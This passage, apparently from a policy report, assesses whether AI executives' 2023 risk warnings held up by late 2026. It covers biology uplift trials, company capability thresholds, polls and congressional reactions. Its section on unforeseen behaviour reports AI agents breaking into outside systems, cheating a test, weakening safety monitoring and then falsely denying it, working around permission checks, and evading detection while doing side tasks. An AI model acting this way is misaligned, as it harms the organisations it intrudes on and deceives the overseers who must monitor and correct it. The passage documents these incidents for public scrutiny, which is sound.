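The leaders and executives avoided the most awkward subject, the suspension of Anthropic's best models, which the company was still negotiating to end. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, said on the record that nobody had addressed the suspension "head-on", and Manthorpe's unnamed sources agreed. Amodei was proposing American leadership in front of the president whose officials had just restricted his company. He may have been sincere, but it would also have been difficult to criticise American control there.

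Mensch told Politico that American companies could use ownership of the standards to become impossible to challenge abroad. An unnamed OpenAI official told Semafor that Canadian prime minister Mark Carney had reacted more favorably, comparing the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, a body he once chaired that monitors the world financial system. The lunch produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

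### Sanders's briefing without the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk; and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In his letter, which Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, Sanders cited the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic because he thought neither it nor OpenAI took the dangers seriously.

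The briefing was due to last an hour, and no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was listed as a speaker, according to Stan (2026), *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The speakers had no frontier model to sell, so senators could hear about catastrophic risk without wondering whether the warnings were meant to promote a product. But the guest list was also one-sided, and a company that disputed Cotra's account of its break-in had no scheduled chance to say so. Sanders had already proposed a pause in AI development, and a week after the briefing he and Casar presented a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, as PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported.

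Outsiders can reconstruct these speakers' views more easily than those of the G7 guests. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* reports that Tegmark, on an earlier public panel with Sanders, put the odds of AI wiping out humanity above Hinton's 10% to 20%. Pekingnology published a transcript of that panel. After the private briefing, Tegmark told Fox News Digital that he wanted an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had also published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, so senators and the public could compare Cotra's claims with a written account.

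### How to make a closed claim checkable

An outside evaluator can check a claim about what a model does by repeating the test. For Mythos, the evaluator would need the same version of the model with the same safeguards removed, the same tools, and a record of failed attempts. The evaluator would also need to run other models on the task, since Garbarino's demonstration and the security experts' letter did not establish how much Mythos added beyond what other models can do. The evaluator could then publish the conclusion and keep the dangerous details secret.

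The US government already has some of the necessary access. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and NIST announced in May 2026 that it would also test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But access alone is not enough. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the voluntary access scheme the White House created in June gives officials 30 days with a model but does not specify what they should evaluate, beyond whether the scheme covers that model.

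Government testers may also have reasons to keep quiet, as the dispute over the classified systems suggests. Foreign testers could provide a second opinion, but in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers, according to a report relayed by Reuters in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The stated aim was to secure US systems first. Such a delay could protect American networks but leave only the US government and the companies to judge a new model.

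In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the Trump administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Independent testing would be most useful if AI companies could not choose which results the testers reported.

Forecasts, such as Anthropic's warning that large cyberattacks had become much more likely in 2026, are harder to check because nobody can rerun them the way they could rerun a test. Officials could ask for the forecast in writing, with a probability, a date and a definition of a large attack, and publish it once the date has passed. Congress could also move briefings from members' offices to closed committee sessions, which normally leave a record. A committee could then let an independent expert with a security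 clearance question the company, and later release the parts of the exchange that are safe to publish.

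## Have the warnings proved accurate?

Most of the warnings were about what AI could or might do, so no outcome could conclusively disprove them. They are easier to test when restated as claims about what would happen, by when and under what conditions. The table restates seven warnings from 2023 in this way and scores them on the evidence up to early December 2026.

| Claim | Speaker | Deadline | Score |
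|---|---|---|---|
| AI contributes major insights in many fields of science and engineering | Amodei | July 2025 to July 2026 | Borne out |
| Without safeguards, AI could fill in all the missing steps in making a biological weapon | Amodei | July 2025 to July 2026 | Partly borne out |
| People use AI in serious cyberattacks | Amodei | July 2025 to July 2026 | Borne out |
| AI is highly persuasive one to one | Altman | None | Borne out |
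| AI disinformation does serious damage to the 2024 US election | Altman | November 2024 | Not borne out |
| AI systems do harm in ways their developers did not foresee | Clark | None | Borne out |
| Loss of control over AI threatens humanity | Altman and Amodei | None | Not yet testable |

The first claim is the easiest to judge, and Amodei was right about the direction and nearly right about the speed. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described models that proposed new hypotheses and sped up drug development. Five months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the next version had solved two open problems in black hole physics and had taken 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Some of the most striking results came a few months after Amodei's deadline.

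### The biology forecast

Amodei's forecast about biological weapons concerned what models would be able to do, so the absence of an attack does not refute it. The best measure is uplift, or how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other available tools. A model that correctly repeats a textbook may provide no uplift, because the person could have read the textbook.

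In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI models help novices with biology work in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked.

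The participants worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Their five tasks represented the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence and used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

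The main test was whether participants could complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

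The researchers pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was wide, from 0.74 (which would mean AI made people less successful) to 2.62. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

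This result does not settle whether later models provide uplift, partly because so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial began a month before Amodei's window opened and ended a month after it opened, so it provides almost no evidence about the models of 2026. Its participants were also novices who typed questions into a chatbot after four hours of training. People who are better at using AI, or who have models connected to specialised biology tools, might get more help. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

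The trial may also have made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project.

### How the companies classified their models

AI companies have classified the later models themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It therefore released the model under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, according to the *System card* (2025), its report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic applied the same standard to Claude Opus 4.5 that November.

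OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "high" capability in biology and chemistry. It called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers tests of biological-risk knowledge and virology troubleshooting for a life-sciences model, and lists trust-based access among its safeguards.

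By 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1** means that a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- **CB-2** means that a model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

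On 24 July 2026, one day before the three-year mark, Anthropic treated its new Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

CB-1 is close to what Amodei forecast, because he worried that many more people would be able to carry out an attack. CB-2 is a higher threshold, so the September and November judgments that models had not reached it are not evidence against his forecast. But Anthropic has not shown that its models meet CB-1. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passed the threshold and that it had "conservatively" treated earlier models as passing.

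The test results for Mythos 5.1 show why this was hard to decide. The model scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic also asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate how much it helped, from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

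The specialists considered the plans they made with the model largely feasible. Anthropic's science fellows also tried to design a dangerous agent, but reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible because of large practical gaps. The model's answers were often too optimistic and sometimes included figures that were only guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the answers caught more of these errors, while others kept working from them.

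The main reason to score the forecast as only partly borne out is that people may still need expertise to notice a model's mistakes. The models of 2026 can fill in many more steps than those of 2023, but a model whose mistakes only an expert would notice has not filled in all the missing pieces. Nobody has published a trial showing whether novices with a 2026 model can complete the laboratory work.

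The results for Mythos 5.2 in November were similar. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a 16-hour exercise involving viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Yet no report from the exercise had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

### Persuasion and the 2024 election

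Altman was right in 2023 about AI's power to persuade. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which covert persuasion was much less effective than open persuasion. A chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them that it was trying to change their minds. After eight weeks, it had moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved opinions by 21 points.

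This difference matters for Altman's warning because he was worried about manipulation, and people who know a chatbot is arguing with them can at least be on their guard. But the experiment covered only one policy, and a small shift could still decide a close election if it affected enough voters.

Other witnesses shared Altman's concern about disinformation in the 2024 election. When Blumenthal asked about it at the July 2023 hearing, Amodei mentioned deepfakes and propaganda. Russell said someone could use AI to write a separate disinformation campaign for each of "a million people before lunch", according to the hearing transcript.

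Some of the AI election disinformation Altman worried about did appear. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice that discouraged them from voting in the primary. But Meta reported that December that AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the year's major elections. Meta had an interest in playing the problem down, and its fact-checkers may have missed convincing fakes. Still, the US presidential election passed without clear evidence that AI disinformation had done serious damage. Altman had expressed a worry, not a firm prediction, so this counts only mildly against his judgment.

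AI companies have found this danger hard to measure. In an Anthropic test, a version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed planned and carried out a simulated influence campaign. It scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models.

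### Unforeseen and uncontrolled behaviour

Clark's 2023 warning about unforeseen harmful behaviour has come true. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, described how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations without the company noticing.

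Russell, who did not run an AI company, asked senators in July 2023 to require a "kill switch" that developers would have to use if an AI system broke into other computers. He was more specific about this danger than Clark was.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported. Four days later, the company described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

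The incidents also made Anthropic less certain about the risk from its own models, so it raised its rating by one level. On 24 July, it had rated the risk from Opus 5 acting against its developers' intentions as very low. On 1 September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from such behaviour as low.

These cases are much less serious than a threat to humanity. The Hugging Face attack was an attempt to cheat on a test. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or permission checks to finish a user's task, rather than to pursue a goal of its own. These and other violations made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

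The incidents show that a developer can fail to contain its own model, which makes one step towards a loss of control more plausible. They cannot show whether a future system would seek power or resist people who tried to stop it. Altman and Amodei gave no date for the gravest danger, so a year passing without it would not prove their warning wrong. There is also some reason to be cautious about good monitoring results, because Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks without detection.

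Amodei told the Senate that biology concerned him most, but that people might also misuse AI in cyberattacks, chemistry and nuclear technology. The cyber warning came true within his time frame. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 had real victims, and the company's September 2026 threat report described further attacks. There is much less public evidence about chemical weapons, and the three chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 disagreed widely. The published tests provide little evidence about nuclear technology.

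### Who supplies the evidence

Much of this evidence comes from the companies that gave the warnings. Anthropic designs many of its own tests, sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. It can also change the thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its safety policy.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these reports in detail, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. But he wrote that such assessments were ultimately "a function of vibes" and that Anthropic should say what score would have counted as crossing the threshold. He was also not convinced that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

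Outside evaluators have examined only part of this question. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten working days of access. It examined whether the model was greatly accelerating AI research at Anthropic, but did not try to verify whether the company had complied with its own thresholds. METR drafted the published summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text.

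Commercial interest could bias a company's classifications in either direction. The CB-1 classification commits Anthropic to stronger safeguards, so the company is unlikely to have chosen it just to reassure people. Its repeated finding that models fall short of CB-2 deserves more suspicion, because reaching CB-2 would presumably have required even stricter safeguards. This judgment matters less in practice because Anthropic voluntarily restricted some biology research on these models.

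The laboratory trial is more independent, though not completely. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic and OpenAI helped to found. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted them about the design but gave them no authority over it. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began, so they could not quietly switch to a more convenient one later. Their main result did not support the industry's warnings.

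The evidence about misbehaving agents is stronger in one respect, because it embarrassed the companies that published it. Hugging Face also had its own records of the attack. But outsiders learned about several of the other incidents only because a company searched its transcripts and chose to publish what it found, so the true number of incidents may be higher.

### When people act on a warning

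A warning can look false because people acted on it. Amodei's written forecast applied only if guardrails were lacking, and Anthropic has since added many. Its protections for models with CB-1 capabilities include filters that block dangerous exchanges in real time, controls on who can bypass them, and security against model theft. If nobody uses Claude to make a biological weapon, that could be because the safeguards worked or because the danger was smaller than Amodei thought.

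Researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing models with their safeguards removed. Hong and colleagues turned off the safety classifiers, and Anthropic's specialists used a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without its usual tendency to refuse. These tests show what the model could do for an attacker who got past the protections, but not how many attackers would try.

Safeguards also differ between companies and change over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, that the biosecurity organisation regularly gives to models from ten developers. Most scores were steady between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. SecureBio had also found that the same model could respond differently to the same prompts on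 different days. A single test at launch is therefore not enough to establish that the guardrails in Amodei's condition are in place.

Acting on an exaggerated warning also has drawbacks. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. Anthropic still blocked work that could be used for good or harm, such as virology and toxicology. The original safeguards had therefore obstructed a lot of legitimate science. This is weak evidence about whether the danger was real, because a filter for a real threat can also block harmless requests.

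Models with weaker safeguards, such as the DeepSeek models Clark criticised in 2025, will eventually provide a rougher test of the forecast. If models that anyone can download match the abilities of Mythos 5.1 and still cause no serious harm for years, Claude's protections will not be a good explanation for the lack of harm.

### How the sceptics did

Mark Zuckerberg expressed scepticism at the closed Senate forum in September 2023, saying that people could already find instructions for biological weapons online. The laboratory trial supports him for novices using mid-2025 models, because they completed the core tasks no more often than people with only the internet.

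His argument looks weaker for the models of 2026. To assess Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had teams of biologists plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of generalists from those of plant specialists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. They also had internet access, so in their view online information alone was not enough. The exercise was small, involved only planning, and relied partly on what participants believed they could have done without the model, so it is weaker evidence than a trial with a comparison group.

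Marcus was sceptical about the speed of progress. He told the Senate in May 2023 that developers were not that close to AGI, and gave 50 years as an illustration of when it might arrive. The scientific results of 2026 make that look far too long, and Amodei's shorter time frame was a much better guide. Altman later predicted that developers would reach AGI before January 2029, which is still two years away. But Marcus warned about manipulation as strongly as Altman did.

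Forecasters who did not run AI companies also overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory. In a companion study to the trial, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet and 27% with AI. The actual success rate was about half the predicted rate with the internet and about a fifth of it with AI. The forecasters had expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25. The trial was too small to rule that out completely, since the researchers' pooled analysis gave a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35 for the core tasks.

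## Did building the systems make the warnings more believable?

Officials had to decide how much to believe Altman and Amodei long before anyone could check their forecasts, so they had to judge the warnings partly by who was giving them. People who build AI systems know things about them that most critics don't, but they also have a commercial interest in selling them.

### How people judge a speaker

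Psychologists usually divide credibility into expertise (whether a speaker is likely to know the truth) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker is likely to tell it). Much of the research on credibility grew out of an experiment that Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published in 1951. Students read identical articles attributed to different sources. An article on atomic submarines, for example, carried the name of either Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students learned about as much either way, but more of them changed their minds when the source was more credible.

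Hovland and Weiss found that the difference had faded a month later, and they called this the sleeper effect. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), a study of how people judge human and AI-written text, explains that people forget where a message came from, so claims from untrustworthy sources become more credible over time. People who distrust an AI executive might therefore find the executive's warning more believable once they forget who gave it.

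Oppenheimer knew more about atomic power than *Pravda*'s journalists, and American students also trusted him more, so comparing them could not separate the two parts of credibility, expertise and trustworthiness. These can differ for the head of an AI company, who may know a great deal and still have reasons to mislead.

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cheap talk, which is any statement a speaker can make without expense or penalty, whether it is true or false. They found that cheap talk can be informative if the speaker and listener want similar things, and that it becomes vaguer as their interests diverge.

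In a simple case of their model, a danger could be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. An official wants rules exactly as strict as the danger requires, while a company wants them stricter by 0.1, perhaps because strict rules would hold back its rivals. The company would exaggerate if the official took its exact figure at face value, so it can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If it wanted rules stricter by 0.25 or more, the official could learn nothing from what it said. A company that wanted weaker rules would have reason to understate the danger, so the official would have to discount its reassurances.

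Michael Spence's 1973 paper on the job market describes a way around this. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but a degree can signal ability, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to earn. The signal has to be harder or more expensive for someone who is bluffing, not just hard or expensive in general.

US courts admit some second-hand "statements against interest", which are statements that were damaging to the person who made them, because people rarely harm themselves by saying something they think is false. A chief executive's warning that the company's product could kill people seems to meet this standard, unless the warning also helps to sell the product.

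### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not estimates for OpenAI or Anthropic. An official starts with a 10% belief that a risk is serious, then sees a company do something. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

(0.10 × *p*) ÷ (0.10 × *p* + 0.90 × *q*)

Here *p* is the chance that the company would do this if the risk were serious, and *q* is the chance that it would if the risk were not serious.

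| What the official sees | *p* | *q* | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from a company with little to gain by it | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| A warning from a company that gains from warning anyway | 90% | 80% | 11% |
| A costly act | 50% | 5% | 53% |

Both companies are equally likely to warn of a serious risk. The second company's warning is nearly worthless as evidence because the company would probably have given the same warning if the risk were not serious. The action that requires a sacrifice is the strongest evidence, even though a company facing a serious risk would take it only half the time.

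A company's failure to make the sacrifice is much weaker evidence. It lowers the official's belief that the danger is real from 10% to about 6%, because many companies would not make the sacrifice even if the danger were real.

The example also assumes that the company knows whether the risk is serious, but in practice it may be mistaken. A sacrifice can show only that the people making it believe what they say, so listeners still have to judge their expertise.

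### Tests of different messengers

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of having built the systems. The closest evidence comes from focus groups that Engagious, a research firm, held in July and August 2026 and described in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial to record their reactions as they listen to a message. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

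The first-round script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, who ran the companies providing the technology, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of. The change had a "sizable persuasive effect", and people stopped dismissing future dangers as fearmongering.

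These results suggest that an incident persuades people better than a chief executive does. But Engagious did not report how many people took part, and it did not assign them to scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the second script, such as by acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Neither script attributed the same warning to a professor, so the tests cannot show whether building AI made the three executives more or less believable.

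People can also become more worried without hearing from a company leader. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a Harvard event in March about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them.

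The audience had chosen to attend and was already much more worried than the general public, so the size of the change is weak evidence of how other people would respond. The difference between newcomers and experts still makes sense, because experts had probably heard the arguments before. Members of Congress are mostly newcomers to AI, so they may be easier to persuade than specialists, regardless of who is speaking.

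Other research gives less reason to think that prominent messengers matter. In one online experiment about AI's environmental impact, it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. Neither was selling AI, so the experiment did not test the effect of a commercial interest. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) discusses the 2023 statement on extinction that Altman signed, and finds little strong evidence that warnings from authority figures had increased public interest in regulating AI. It predates the much sharper warnings of September 2026.

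### Whom the public trusts

By late September 2026, most Americans shared the executives' fear but did not trust them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot.

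These two majorities must overlap, so at least 47% of adults were worried about human survival and also distrusted the people running AI companies. Their distrust did not stop them from believing in the danger. It may have added to their concern, because a dangerous technology is more frightening when its developer is untrustworthy.

Two other September polls are consistent with this. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warning that the technology could destroy humanity. *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which nearly three in four said technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm. All three polls followed a summer of AI break-ins, so they cannot show how much of the fear came from the executives'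 warnings.

*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries for CARMA, a company that measures media coverage. Academics were the most trusted voices on AI, and chief executives were among the least trusted. The question covered chief executives in general, including those who only use AI in their businesses, so it is an imperfect measure of trust in Altman or Amodei.

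A US survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found a similar preference. People looking for guidance on AI safety trusted university researchers, international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists, though one in five trusted nobody. The institute benefits if people trust nonprofits, but the CARMA survey, which had a different sponsor, also put academics ahead.

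Trust in AI companies could also weaken support for the rules their leaders request. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted companies to develop AI safely tended to support regulation less, while people who trusted the government to regulate AI supported it more. This is only a correlation, but someone who thinks Anthropic is careful might believe Amodei's warning and conclude that Anthropic can deal with the problem itself.

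### Congress listened to the staff first

The biggest reaction in Congress began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two current Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction.

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that by Friday, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee.

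Amodei called for slower development only on Saturday 12 September, so his call cannot have caused the first wave of reaction. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports his warning that, without more work on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman then agreed that the industry should slow down.

The executives' calls may have had some effect of their own. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, said he had spoken with Klobuchar that night about a "path forward" on legislation, according to the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). But the two senators were already working on it, and Coxon's post had put pressure on Congress all week. Hawley had also opened an investigation into OpenAI that week in response to the Hugging Face break-in.

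Staff researchers have an advantage over most professors because they have worked on the models, and over chief executives because they have less to gain. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and, Solender reports, gave up his Anthropic equity when he left. Hubinger and Marks sacrificed less, since current employees usually keep a financial stake in their company, but they risked annoying their employer.

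Senators again cited employees in November, after Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models could not be released safely. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, as saying, "The people inside AI companies are sounding the alarm." Schatz said the alarm was "nearly universal" and that waiting until the following year was indefensible. Eighteen months earlier, he had told Altman he did not think anyone on his side of the committee was proposing European-style approval of models.

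These reactions suggest that building the systems made the staff's warnings more persuasive, at least to Democrats. Bengio and Hinton had given similar warnings for three years without prompting a comparable week of reactions in Congress. But the timing could also explain the difference, because Coxon wrote after the summer's break-ins, when an academic's warning might also have received more attention.

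Some lawmakers doubted the staff too. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Others believed the warnings but doubted that Congress would act. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner told the Associated Press.

### Trump, Miliband and Moreno

President Trump rejected the warnings. On 14 September, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and wrote that the latest hoax was the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported that he also called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail.

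Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want to be regulated. A statement against interest can be persuasive because a listener who cannot see how the speaker benefits may conclude that the speaker is sincere. Trump instead suspected a hidden motive, so the executives' request for regulation, which might have reassured someone else, counted against them.

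Britain's Ed Miliband had the opposite reaction at the UN nine days later, saying the executives were right that governments could not leave it to companies to prevent disaster. The executives' admission carries more weight than the same statement from a professor because they run AI companies. But Britain did not depend entirely on their word, since its AI Security Institute tests frontier models. The government also already favoured common standards, so the speeches may have given Miliband a useful argument without changing his mind.

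In a letter to Amodei on 5 October, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused him of "panic-inducing commentary" and asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He wanted Amodei to talk about national security instead, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*. Moreno also quoted Coxon and Hubinger, treating the staff's warnings as part of the same problem.

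AI executives had lost goodwill in both parties by late October. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) summed up that message as "please shut up", which was the reporter's phrase, not an official's. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said people could not trust billionaires to make decisions about their safety. A person can share Khanna's objection to letting executives decide and still believe everything they say about the danger.

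A more specific complaint was that Anthropic had withheld information about incidents in which its models affected government websites. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning them. Anthropic told officials on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete.

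Finishing a review before reporting its results is defensible, but the delay damaged builders' main advantage as witnesses, which is that they know their own models. Officials have less reason to rely on that knowledge if they think a company warns them about distant dangers but holds back recent incidents.

### Did the warnings cost the companies anything?

Moreno assumed talk of extinction should frighten investors. If he is right, Amodei was speaking against his own interest. Moreno wrote in the letter that investors were discussing a valuation for Anthropic of nearly $2 trillion, so even a small loss of confidence would have been very expensive.

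Other critics think the warnings were good for business. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warning of extinction can advertise the technology's extraordinary power. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, the companies could also present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed money from the stock market. The related charge that they wanted rules to protect them from competitors depends on what those rules would have required.

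Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers such as the military use of AI. That may be true for some listeners, but both companies had published accounts of break-ins by their own models, and Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow down. A company trying to distract people from its failures would probably not have cited that attack.

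*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) makes the fullest case that the leaders are sincere. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion about superintelligence destroying humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and he did not work in technology, so he could not have been promoting a product. Altman's remark about superhuman machine intelligence, which Blumenthal read out in 2023, also predates OpenAI, but only by months.

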